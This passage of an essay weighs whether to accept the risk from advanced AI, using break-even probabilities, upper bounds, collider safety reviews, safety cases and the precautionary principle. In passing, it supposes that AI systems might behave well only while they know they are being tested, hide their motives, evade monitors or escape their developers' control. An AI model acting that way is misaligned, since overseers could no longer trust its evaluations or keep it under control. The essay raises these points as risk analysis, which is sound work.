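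This argument depends on two estimates that are as easy to choose to fit the verdict as p(doom) is. One is the two-percentage-point difference in risk with and without the company. If the company's presence speeds up the race, so that the risk would be only 23 percent without it, the company should stop. The other is the chance that its rivals would follow if it stopped. If that chance is above about 12 percent, stopping is better even with the original figures, because −1.7 × 0.88 is about −1.5.

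Every company can give this reason by pointing to the others, and nobody has measured either number. Outsiders can still test the reason by looking at how the company responds to proposed agreements. If it continues only because its rivals would, it should prefer an enforceable agreement under which they all stop. It may have good reasons to reject a particular agreement, for example if some rivals could cheat. But if it opposes every such agreement, its rivals are probably not its main reason for continuing.

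## Putting an upper bound on the risk

If every estimate still open lay below break-even, people could accept the risk without agreeing on how to average the estimates or choose from a range. An *upper bound* could make that possible. It is a figure that someone has shown the risk to lie below, with a stated level of confidence and stated grounds. In the running example, a bound of 8 percent would rule out the two forecasters' estimates of 20 and 60 percent, and nobody would need to settle whether the risk is 1 percent or 5 percent.

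An upper bound of 2 percent is a claim that the risk is no higher than 2 percent, though it could be much lower. This differs from an estimate of 2 percent, which is only a best guess, and the risk could well be higher. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) suggests judging whether a bound is low enough by asking whether we would still go ahead if we knew the risk was exactly that high.

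Kent also describes a risk estimate that seemed to come from a calculation but had no basis. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In a 1959 interview, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found good arguments against a runaway reaction in the physicists' analysis, but no probability and nothing from which to derive one. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent he thought Compton had made the figure up. Bethe also thought it was far too high, so a baseless estimate can overstate a risk as well as understate it.

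A *well-founded bound* specifies the event and the period it covers, gives a level of confidence, rests on grounds that others can check, and allows for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Compton's figure met only the first condition.

### Trials without a failure

The simplest grounds for a bound are a long record without a failure. If each trial has a probability p of ending in disaster, and the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

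(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If the risk were 10 percent per trial, thirty clean trials in a row would happen only about 4 percent of the time. Thirty clean trials therefore put an upper bound of about 10 percent on the risk, and 300 put it at about 1 percent.

This bound applies to a single trial. Someone who takes a 1 percent risk a hundred times has a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster. The 95 percent confidence level describes the method, which sets the bound too low at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular bound is correct, which also depends on what we had reason to believe before the trials.

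The rule applies only if the trials are independent and representative, and tests of today's AI systems are neither. Suppose a company runs 300 safety tests made up of ten situations, each worded in thirty slightly different ways. If the wording never affects the result, the company has effectively run ten trials, and the bound is 26 percent instead of 1 percent. Even if all 300 tests were very different, they would test one model with one training history, so a single hidden flaw could affect the system in real use without showing up in any of them.

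A representative trial of the transition to superintelligence would carry the same risk as the transition itself. Testing a present system in a closed environment can't show how a far more capable one would behave with access to money, computers and people. A system that recognizes the test may also behave well only until the test ends. The transition would happen once, and nobody has run a trial of it, so n = 0 and the rule gives no upper bound.

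Humanity's survival so far doesn't supply the missing trials either. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out that observers always find themselves in a place that has escaped destruction. Even if cosmic disasters destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the survivors would see no such disaster in their own past. Their bound on the risk from natural disasters avoids this bias, but they warn that it does not generally cover disasters that only new technology makes possible.

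### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Without a record of trials, a bound has to come from an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. When a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives only the risk on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. The total risk is

(risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is unsound × chance that it is unsound)

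In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

Now suppose a company claims that its AI carries a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe.

| Chance that the argument is unsound | Risk if it is unsound | Total risk | Value of developing AI |
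|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 1.1% | +0.89 |
| 30% | 40% | 12% | −0.21 |

The second total is above the break-even point of 10 percent, although the company's claim is only a hundredth of that. In both cases, almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of error. A cleverer calculation that reduced the claimed 0.1 percent to zero would barely change either total.

The risk if the argument is unsound is hard to estimate. A reasonable starting point is whatever we would have believed without the argument, but that brings back the disagreement about p(doom). We can avoid this by assuming the worst, a 100 percent risk if the argument is unsound. The total risk is then at most 5.1 percent in the first case, which is still below break-even, but could be as high as 30 percent in the second. A sufficiently reliable argument can therefore justify accepting the risk even to someone who would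 otherwise expect certain disaster. That person needs to be about 90 percent sure that the argument is sound if break-even is 10 percent, and about 98 percent sure if it is 1.9 percent, the lowest of Jones's thresholds.

Error rates in other careful work suggest how often a careful argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1 to 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious errors is probably higher. Even hospital staff, who have strong reason to get simple arithmetic right, make mistakes in around 1 to 2 percent of drug doses.

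"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible errors in an argument into those of theory, model and calculation. A theory can be sound while the model built on it leaves something out. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored how much one form of lithium would add. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. For AI, the theory would explain how training shapes what a system tries to do, and the model would describe a particular system and its safeguards. If we were 95 percent sure of the theory, 95 percent sure of the model given the theory, and 95 percent sure of the calculation given both, the argument would still have a 14 percent chance of being wrong.

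An error in a moderate estimate could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than claimed, but when an argument puts the risk close to zero, there is far more room for it to be higher. Another objection is that the formula forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that we have no more reason to fear dropping the pencil than holding on to it, so the two risks cancel. That answer doesn't work for advanced AI, because people have described specific ways it could cause a catastrophe. The dangers of refusing AI may offset some of the risk, but somebody has to estimate them.

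### The first collider bounds

Physicists have tried to bound the risk that a new machine would destroy the world. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks. If a strangelet were stable enough and had a negative charge, it might absorb ordinary nuclei until it had consumed the Earth.

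Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, and this was the usual argument that colliders were safe. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out that these natural collisions might not be representative. A cosmic ray hits the Moon at nearly the speed of light, so any strangelet it produced would fly off at high speed and probably break apart. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest.

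They looked instead at rare collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in newly forming stars and make them explode, so the number of exploding stars astronomers see limits how often this can happen. Their bound on the risk works out at 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years. They called this bound "safe and stringent" and concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years.

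Kent pointed out that this conclusion does not follow. At the bound, the expected number of disasters over 500 million years is one, which means a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth in that time. He also multiplied the ten-year bound by the world's population of 6 billion to get 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that nobody would have authorized RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

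Brookhaven's own reviewers had made a worse mistake. According to Kent, the first version of their report gave several bounds, one as weak as 1 in 10,000, and described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They dropped the phrase after he criticized it. In the revised report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues decline to say what risk would be acceptable and rely mainly on theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets can't form. The weakest bound in that version was 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths.

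Kent later noticed that the reviewers' bounds also lacked a confidence level. If the risk were equal to one of these bounds, the Moon would still have had a 37 percent chance of surviving, so its survival is weak evidence that the risk is lower. A bound with 95 percent confidence would be three times as high.

Kent's most important objection for AI, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), is that data alone can never establish a bound. To claim a risk below 2 in 100 million, we need at least that much confidence in every assumption that connects the data to the collider. For example, the Moon's surface has plenty of iron but very little gold, so its survival gives no useful bound if only collisions between very heavy nuclei make strangelets. The argument from exploding stars fails if strangelets decay after, say, a year, because they would vanish in space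 long before reaching a star, but one made on Earth could still have time to do damage.

Jaffe and colleagues accept that such loopholes exist, but reply that no one can put an upper bound on the risk if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics. They add that a loophole in the evidence from space does not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. A catastrophe would still require several well-supported theoretical arguments to be wrong at once.

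Kent was right that nobody had established the published bounds, but the reviewers had good reason to think the real risk was tiny because they had a tested theory of how matter behaves. People who believe advanced AI is safe can also point to loopholes in the arguments for danger, but they have no comparable theory to rely on where evidence is lacking.

### Correcting the corrections

Tegmark and Bostrom later noticed that our own survival biased part of the evidence. RHIC had by then been running for five years, and Ord and colleagues treat the bias as a demonstrated flaw in an important safety argument. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to repair the argument using the age of the Earth. They reasoned that if cosmic disasters were common, most civilizations would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. This implied at most one natural catastrophe per billion years. They combined that limit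 with the Brookhaven report's conclusion that natural collisions were at least a thousand times more likely than the collider to cause a disaster, and put the collider's yearly risk below one in a trillion.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent claims that the repair contains a fundamental error. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years does not depend on when it formed, so we cannot infer that rate from the Earth's formation date. His objection is weaker for one scenario, a collapse of the vacuum of space, which could destroy a region before it had any planets. He also notes that, under the Brookhaven report's most cautious assumptions, natural collisions are only ten times as dangerous as the collider, which would make the bound a hundred times weaker.

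Experts published a bound, other experts found a flaw in it, and the correction was also open to a serious objection. This happened in a field with well-tested theories and precise measurements. Assuming only a 5 percent chance of error in an argument about superintelligence seems optimistic by comparison.

### Several arguments for the same conclusion

The safety reviews for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the larger machine at CERN, were better. The main worry was that it might produce tiny black holes. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculate that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of 100,000 complete LHC programs on Earth, and about 10³¹ across the visible universe. The 3/n rule would turn the first figure into a bound of 0.003 percent and the second into one of about 3 × 10⁻²⁹ percent. But the reviewers could not simply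 count trials because, as with strangelets, any black holes produced by cosmic rays would move fast, while those produced by the collider would be slow.

They relied on a study by Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, which gives several arguments that such black holes would be harmless. Basic quantum physics implies that they would decay almost instantly. If that is wrong, many of them would be electrically charged, and the charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, both of which have survived. This argument doesn't cover black holes that are both stable and neutral, so the study also calculates how quickly those could grow.

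How fast a black hole would grow depends on how far the effects of any extra dimensions of space extend. If the distance is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter), a black hole would take longer than the solar system's natural lifetime to grow large. If it is above about 15 ångströms, cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that destroyed dense stars known to be over a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls within at least one of them. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside the stars.

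Ord and colleagues think this structure makes the case much stronger, because each argument applies if the previous one fails. If three independent arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 percent. But if they share an assumption with a 2 percent chance of being false, the chance that all three fail is at least 2 percent, however many more arguments that share it we add.

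Even so, they did not think the LHC report should be the final word. Suppose society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the safety case has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed. Then the risk of disaster if the case is flawed would have to be below 0.15 percent, and nobody had argued that it was that low.

The final reports also sounded more certain than their evidence justified. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that the official review found "no conceivable danger", a stronger claim than the study it relied on had made. Mangano co-wrote both the review and the study, and four of the review's five authors worked at CERN. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability of a black-hole disaster, but Mangano mentioned one below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. The chance of a mistake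 in the argument is far greater than that, so the total risk can't be that small.

Both colliders later ran without causing a catastrophe. That is only weak evidence that the original bounds were sound, because a collider with a 1 percent risk of destroying the Earth would probably have left it intact too.

### Safety cases for AI

AI risk should be easier to bound than collider risk in one respect, because the bound can be much looser. Kent compared collider experiments with rules for nuclear waste and concluded that a collider's yearly risk should be far below one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵), although he allowed that its benefits might justify a higher limit. In the running example, the benefits of AI are large enough that any well-founded bound below 10 percent would be enough, but even that is hard to justify.

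An upper bound could come from a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the idea to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Engineers start a safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until they retire the system. These updates matter for AI because a case written for one version of a model may no longer hold once the developer changes the model or connects it to new tools.

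A safety case sets out its grounds in a form that critics can attack, but it does not automatically produce a probability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0, one of the most developed methods for measuring confidence, to a case about people misusing AI for cyberattacks. It reports significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can reliably put an absolute probability on a safety case's main claim. The method may still help people choose between systems by showing which has the stronger case, but the risk from both could be above break-even.

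The people who rely on a safety case may also not understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a case that looks coherent but that nobody really understands. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it. They also want every simplification in the argument listed, with reasons for thinking each one is accurate enough for the decision.

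They tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code, and on the argument by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They have designed the tests for decision-makers but have not yet given them to anyone. If the tests work, they could reduce the chance that a flaw goes unnoticed, which is the part of the formula that matters most, but they would not by themselves measure that chance.

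### From test results to a probability

Developers test AI systems for many warning signs, such as deception or the ability to carry out cyberattacks. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) argues that these tests mostly measure isolated failures, so it is unclear how to combine the results into an estimate of overall risk. It groups the signs under misaligned motives, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring, and divides these into 13 measurable aspects.

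As with Carlsmith's premises, multiplying separate probabilities for the three could understate the risk, because a system much more capable than its testers realize may also be better at hiding its motives and evading its monitors. Test scores can show which systems look more dangerous, but turning them into a probability requires knowing how often systems with such scores cause a catastrophe, and there is no record of that.

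Quantitative risk models produce numbers for narrower harms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the harm that specific attack scenarios would cause without AI, then uses both human experts and language models to estimate how much AI would change each step. It combines these estimates in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of how the probability of each step depends on others. Repeated random sampling from the network gives a range of possible results instead of a single figure. The related paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) presents the general approach.

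In an invented example of such a model, criminals attempt 1,000 attacks of a certain kind each year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the expected annual loss is $50 million. If AI increases the attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 7 percent, the loss rises to $84 million, or 68 percent more. If experts can only say that the new success rate is between 5 and 10 percent, the loss is between $60 million and $120 million.

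Even the top of that range is not an upper bound on the harm from AI-assisted crime, because the total leaves out attacks the modelers didn't think of. But the approach has the advantage that people can test its predictions, because cyberattacks happen often. Ord and colleagues recommend checking risk models against smaller and more common disasters in this way. A model that predicts ordinary cybercrime well would deserve more trust about larger attacks, but it would give us little reason to trust the same modelers about a superintelligence that escapes human control.

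Some numbers in formal models are not results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) considers a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and governments cap it. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 percent in one version and from 25 to 10 percent in another. The paper states that these figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of catastrophe risk, so they do not show that safety cases can bring the risk down to break-even. The 75 and 40 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The 10 percent comes from assuming that the system reduces the cumulative hazard (the danger at each moment, added up over the whole period) by the same proportion in both versions.

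### What experts can add

The only numbers available for extinction itself come from people's judgment. *Structured expert judgment* tries to make these more reliable. Organizers typically ask experts for ranges, test the experts on questions with known answers, and give more weight to those whose ranges contain the right answer about as often as they should. This can work well for the failure of a pump or a dam, where the test questions resemble the real one. For superintelligence, skill at familiar questions may not carry over, which is the problem Narayanan and Kapoor raised about forecasters.

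*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such judgments anyway. The engineers who warned about the Challenger shuttle had no large statistical trials either, and when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to decide with whatever rough probabilities they can get. This is a good reason to use expert estimates in a decision, but they are not bounds, because experts can share the same mistake.

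An upper bound drawn from the surveys would not be reassuring. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 26 percent of respondents put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 25 percent or more. A bound that covers 95 percent of the answers must therefore be at least 25 percent, far above break-even in the running example. It would also measure only the spread of opinion, since the true risk may lie outside the range of answers.

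Experts could at least make clear how little supports their figures. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving a range of probabilities together with a judgment of whether the knowledge behind it is strong, moderate or weak. Its example is software that screens job applicants, but the principle applies here. An expert who writes "below 10 percent, based on weak knowledge" is being more honest than one who writes "3 percent", and warns the reader not to treat the 10 percent as a well-founded bound.

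### Bounding one system at a time

The most promising bounds concern systems that already exist. If a model can't carry out the steps that a catastrophe would require, its developer can argue that the risk is low without a theory of superintelligence, and outsiders can try to prove the developer wrong. Kent favors having one team defend the safety argument and another attack it, as do Ord and colleagues. Such a bound applies only to that model, in the uses and with the tools that the developer tested.

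Bounding the risk from each system does not automatically bound the risk of developing advanced AI. Suppose developers release ten increasingly capable systems, each with a 1 percent bound. The combined risk could be as high as 9.6 percent, which is almost at break-even. If each bound had a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were correct would be only about 60 percent. The argument that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe also no longer applies once the system is strong enough to bring the benefits meant to justify the risk.

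## Whether acceptance should wait for an upper bound

Nobody has a well-founded upper bound on the risk from superintelligence. If people should accept that risk only once such a bound is below the break-even probability, they must refuse for now, even if their best estimate is 1 percent.

A less demanding rule than waiting for an upper bound is to accept on the mean, going ahead whenever the average estimate is below break-even, however widely the estimates vary. A more demanding rule is to insist on near-zero risk, refusing until the danger is negligible, for example below 0.1 percent, whatever the benefits. The table applies the three rules to the running example, in which break-even is 10 percent.

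| What people know about the risk | Accept on the mean | Require a bound | Require near-zero risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.02%, bound 0.05% | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Mean 3%, bound 5% | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| Mean 3%, no bound below 25% | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Mean 17.5%, no bound below 60% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Accepting the risk based on its mean and requiring an upper bound first give different answers only in the third row. That row covers anyone who puts the risk at a few percent but can't rule out 25 percent.

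A bound slightly below 10 percent may not be enough. Suppose people are 95 percent sure that the risk is below 8 percent. If they assume that catastrophe is certain when the bound is wrong, the total risk could be as high as 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 100, or 12.6 percent. To keep the total under 10 percent at 95 percent confidence, the bound has to be below about 5.3 percent. At 99 percent confidence, a bound of 9 percent would be low enough. The exact proposal is therefore to accept only if the risk stays below break-even after allowing for the chance that the bound is wrong.

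Requiring near-zero risk makes sense only for someone with extreme values. A limit of 0.1 percent implies that one catastrophe outweighs 999 successes. Some people think extinction is that bad or worse, because it would prevent all future lives. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. This reasoning also doesn't clearly support refusing AI, since a world without AI has some risk of extinction too.

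### Reasons to require a bound

People who wrongly refuse AI can change their minds later, whereas extinction is permanent. Suppose the true risk is 2 percent, so that developing AI is worth 0.8. If people refuse for ten years and the gain from success shrinks by 2.5 percent a year, developing AI is then worth about 0.58, so they lose 0.22 by waiting. If the true risk is 30 percent and they go ahead, they lose 2, and they may not survive to correct the mistake.

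A supporter of the mean can answer that expected value already includes this difference. The −9 stands for everything a catastrophe would destroy, and comparing acting now with acting later accounts for the chance to reconsider. Adding a penalty because extinction is permanent would count the same loss twice.

This answer is correct if the mean is correct. But in the example of the five forecasters, the verdict changes once the most worried forecaster gets a weight of about 6 percent, and few people could justify choosing a weight of 3 percent rather than 10 percent. A bound that ruled out the 60 percent estimate would remove the need to choose a weight for it.

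Another reason for a bound is that wrongly accepting can lead to a loss of up to 9, while wrongly refusing leads to a loss of at most 1, when AI would have been perfectly safe. Here too, the mean accounts for this in principle, because it gives high estimates their full effect. In practice, people often use a best guess or a median instead, which leaves out much of the danger. The simplest correction is to calculate the mean, which doesn't require a bound.

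The case for requiring an upper bound is stronger when several companies decide separately. If each of the five forecasters ran an AI company and relied on their own estimate, the three who put the risk at 0.4, 2 and 5 percent would go ahead, although the mean of all five estimates is 17.5 percent. Even if the other four refused, the most optimistic forecaster could still expose everyone to the risk. Requiring companies to show outsiders a bound would prevent this. A joint decision based on the pooled estimate would too, but companies can start work without waiting for a joint decision.

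A bound is also harder to manipulate than a mean, which someone can lower just by giving the worried forecasters less weight. Anyone defending a bound has to state their grounds, and a critic needs only one serious gap to defeat it, as Kent showed with the colliders. People can still manipulate a bound by defining catastrophe narrowly, considering only a short period or accepting a low level of confidence. Opponents can abuse the process too, by inventing a new objection whenever someone answers the last one. Both sides would need to agree in advance on the standard of proof and on who decides whether an argument meets it.

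### What the requirement would cost

If nobody can establish an upper bound on the risk, requiring one amounts to a ban. Such a requirement resembles the strongest form of the *precautionary principle*, the idea that people should guard against a serious harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. Sunstein (2003) explains in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that this form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and calls for regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Requiring a bound is more permissive in one respect, because it allows a risk of up to 10 percent in the running example.

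Drug companies already have to show that their products are safe enough to sell, and supporters can cite this as a precedent for requiring an upper bound. The precedent is imperfect because drug companies can run trials, while nobody can run a representative trial of the transition to superintelligence. A better defense is that failing to find a bound is itself informative. Barrett and colleagues suggest that being unable to understand a highly advanced AI may be useful to know. Anyone who proposes the requirement should still admit that it means refusal for now and say what evidence would end the refusal, since otherwise they are asking for a permanent ban without defending it.

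The requirement also seems one-sided, because people rarely demand a bound on the dangers of refusing. According to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the main problem with the precautionary principle is that it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. For a similar reason, Bostrom rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will probably die soon without it.

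The comparison with surgery shows why we also need to estimate the risk of refusing. It doesn't show that we should accept the risk from AI, because surgeons have records of earlier patients and we have no such record for AI. Suppose refusing leaves a 5 percent chance of some other catastrophe, also worth −9, which successful AI would have prevented. Refusing is then worth −0.45, and the break-even risk from AI rises from 10 to 14.5 percent. If the chance of the other catastrophe could be anywhere from 0 to 5 percent, break-even could be anywhere from 10 to 14.5 percent, so an upper bound of 12 percent on the risk from AI wouldn't settle whether to accept it.

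A temporary refusal is easier to defend than a permanent one. If that 5 percent danger is spread evenly over a century, refusing for ten years carries only about a 0.5 percent risk, and people can reconsider at the end. But they would still need an upper bound on the dangers of those ten years, and nobody has a good one for engineered pandemics or nuclear war.

Delay leads to deaths even if no other catastrophe happens. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI would have saved all of them, a year spent looking for an upper bound leads to as many expected deaths as a 0.76 percentage point risk of killing the world's 8.2 billion people. A year's search is justified if it reduces the risk by more than that, either by making AI safer or by revealing a danger in time. A 20-year search would lead to as many expected deaths as a 15-point risk. Someone who puts the risk at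 5 percent couldn't justify it on these grounds, because even removing the whole risk would save fewer people than would die during the delay.

This calculation favors AI because it assumes a system would prevent every death from the day it arrived, which none would. It also ignores future generations, who would lose a few years of progress if AI were delayed but would never exist if humanity went extinct. Someone who counts them equally with people alive today could justify a much longer search.

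The last objection is that a bound with poor grounds is just another guess. If a panel of experts declares the risk to be below 5 percent because it can't think of a way for an AI system to cause a catastrophe, that bound is still only the panel's opinion. Calling it a bound may do harm if it persuades people to stop looking for problems. The ratings of knowledge that Wilson and colleagues recommend would help, because a government could then accept only bounds based on strong knowledge. A low rating wouldn't be a criticism of the assessors, since even a careful assessment rests on weak knowledge when there is little data.

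That solution makes the first problem worse. Nobody can supply a bound for superintelligence under strict standards of evidence, but loose standards would let a company supply whatever bound it needs. Strict standards are better, because a loose bound appears to give more protection than the mean but doesn't. Requiring a bound for the transition to superintelligence then amounts to refusing the transition until people understand much more, and supporters of the requirement have to show that the benefits of refusing outweigh the downsides.

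### Sunstein on worst cases

Regulators in other fields have struggled with the same problem. According to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), the White House has reviewed every significant American regulation since 1981 using a cost-benefit analysis. But under *deep uncertainty*, when officials can't put confident probabilities on the possible harms, specialists in decision-making haven't agreed on a method for them to use.

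Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, argues that officials can sometimes manage without exact probabilities, as in cases of what he calls *bounded uncertainty*. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it, even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits lie. If everyone knew that the risk from AI was between 1 and 5 percent, the decision in the running example would be just as easy. The proposed requirement is for an upper bound like that 5 percent, so Sunstein's method works for AI only once someone has one.

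He sees no basis in past frequencies or personal degrees of belief for saying whether the probability that AI produces horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. He therefore considers the worst-case rule.

The philosopher John Rawls thought this rule made sense in special circumstances, when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain beyond the safe option, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes the other options might bring. Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. In his example, one choice leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, a sensible person takes the second, because an extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

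Sunstein objects that avoiding the worst case seldom means giving up so little. Eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would also eliminate what he calls extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Rawls's second condition fails for anyone who cares about those gains, such as a patient with a disease that AI might cure. It could hold for people who are healthy, comfortable and doubtful that AI will improve their lives much.

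He also objects that a society may face many dangers at once. Suppose there are ten hazards that might be catastrophic, with unknown probabilities, and several others that are very bad and up to 90 percent likely. If the society pays whatever is necessary to remove even one of the ten, it may have nothing left for the harms that are almost certain.

Sunstein recommends asking how much worse the worst case is and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option leads to either 10 or −5 and another to either 15 or −6. The worst-case rule favors the first. That is wise if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it hardly matters and 15 is far better than 10. With AI, both differences are huge. His earlier paper *Maximin* describes technological "miracles", which may bring extraordinarily high payoffs, as a possible mirror image of worst-case scenarios.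 If an official considers only one of these extremes, that choice determines whether the risk looks acceptable.

Sunstein thinks no simple rule works in the hardest cases and people have to use their judgment. He judges that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe, including one from AI, is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He accepts that people may take too many precautions as a result.

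Sunstein's conclusion is a better argument for expensive safeguards than for waiting until someone has an upper bound. A government that spends too much on testing AI loses some money, while one that refuses AI unnecessarily loses the entire gain from success, a loss he warned about earlier in the same paper.

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives two other reasons for extra caution: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Both are good reasons to distrust a government that says the risk is acceptable. But they are errors in applying expected value, and a government could correct them by calculating the mean honestly. Only his remaining reason, the difference between known and unknown probabilities, supports asking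 for more than the mean.

### Policies for any level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose choosing policies that suit many levels of risk. Many of the policies they propose in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* build *resilience*, the capacity to limit damage when something goes wrong. These policies include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, a duty to report harmful incidents and more money for research on AI risks.

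*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, illustrates the approach with cybersecurity. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers could use these tools, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the tools to fix the flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such transitions were painful. When malware first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They now want similar help for schools, hospitals and power grids. They also want better screening of synthetic biology orders, which would make it harder to produce a biological weapon with or without AI.

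Narayanan and Kapoor also give a practical argument against holding AI back. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the methods for building AI are widely known. They estimate that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. A country that demanded a bound from its own companies might therefore gain little time unless other countries did the same. To enforce the rule everywhere, governments would need increasing control over what people can build and publish. This is a serious objection to a national rule but a weaker one to an international rule, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries could cooperate closely enough.

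In their view, a government needs a stronger justification when it acts before anyone has demonstrated a harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for it, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. Requiring an upper bound would mean acting before anyone has demonstrated a harm. Whether it would also restrict people who aren't responsible depends on the danger. If a terrorist misuses an AI system, the developer didn't commit the attack, but if a system escapes its developer's control, the developer built the thing that caused the harm. Their case against restricting companies is therefore much stronger for misuse than for loss of control, which accounts for much of the fear of extinction.

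Suppose, in the running example, that a resilience program costs 0.02 and prevents a fifth of all catastrophes. If people are going to develop AI anyway, the program is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 1 percent. Four of the five forecasters would support it, and the fifth would lose very little. But it lowers their estimates only to 0.3, 1.6, 4, 16 and 48 percent. Three are still below the break-even point for developing AI and two are above it, so the forecasters still disagree about whether to go ahead.

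Resilience might also prevent far fewer catastrophes if the danger is a superintelligence. A system far more capable than people might find a way around the software updates and laboratory controls that work against human attackers. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people can reduce the risk sufficiently by controlling AI systems without aligning them.

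The case for one group of their proposals, which includes encouraging competition and the open release of models, depends on how large the risk is. They acknowledge that these measures would help if AI develops like other technologies but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing the measures cautiously and being ready to change course, but even this advice requires a view about how likely superintelligence is.

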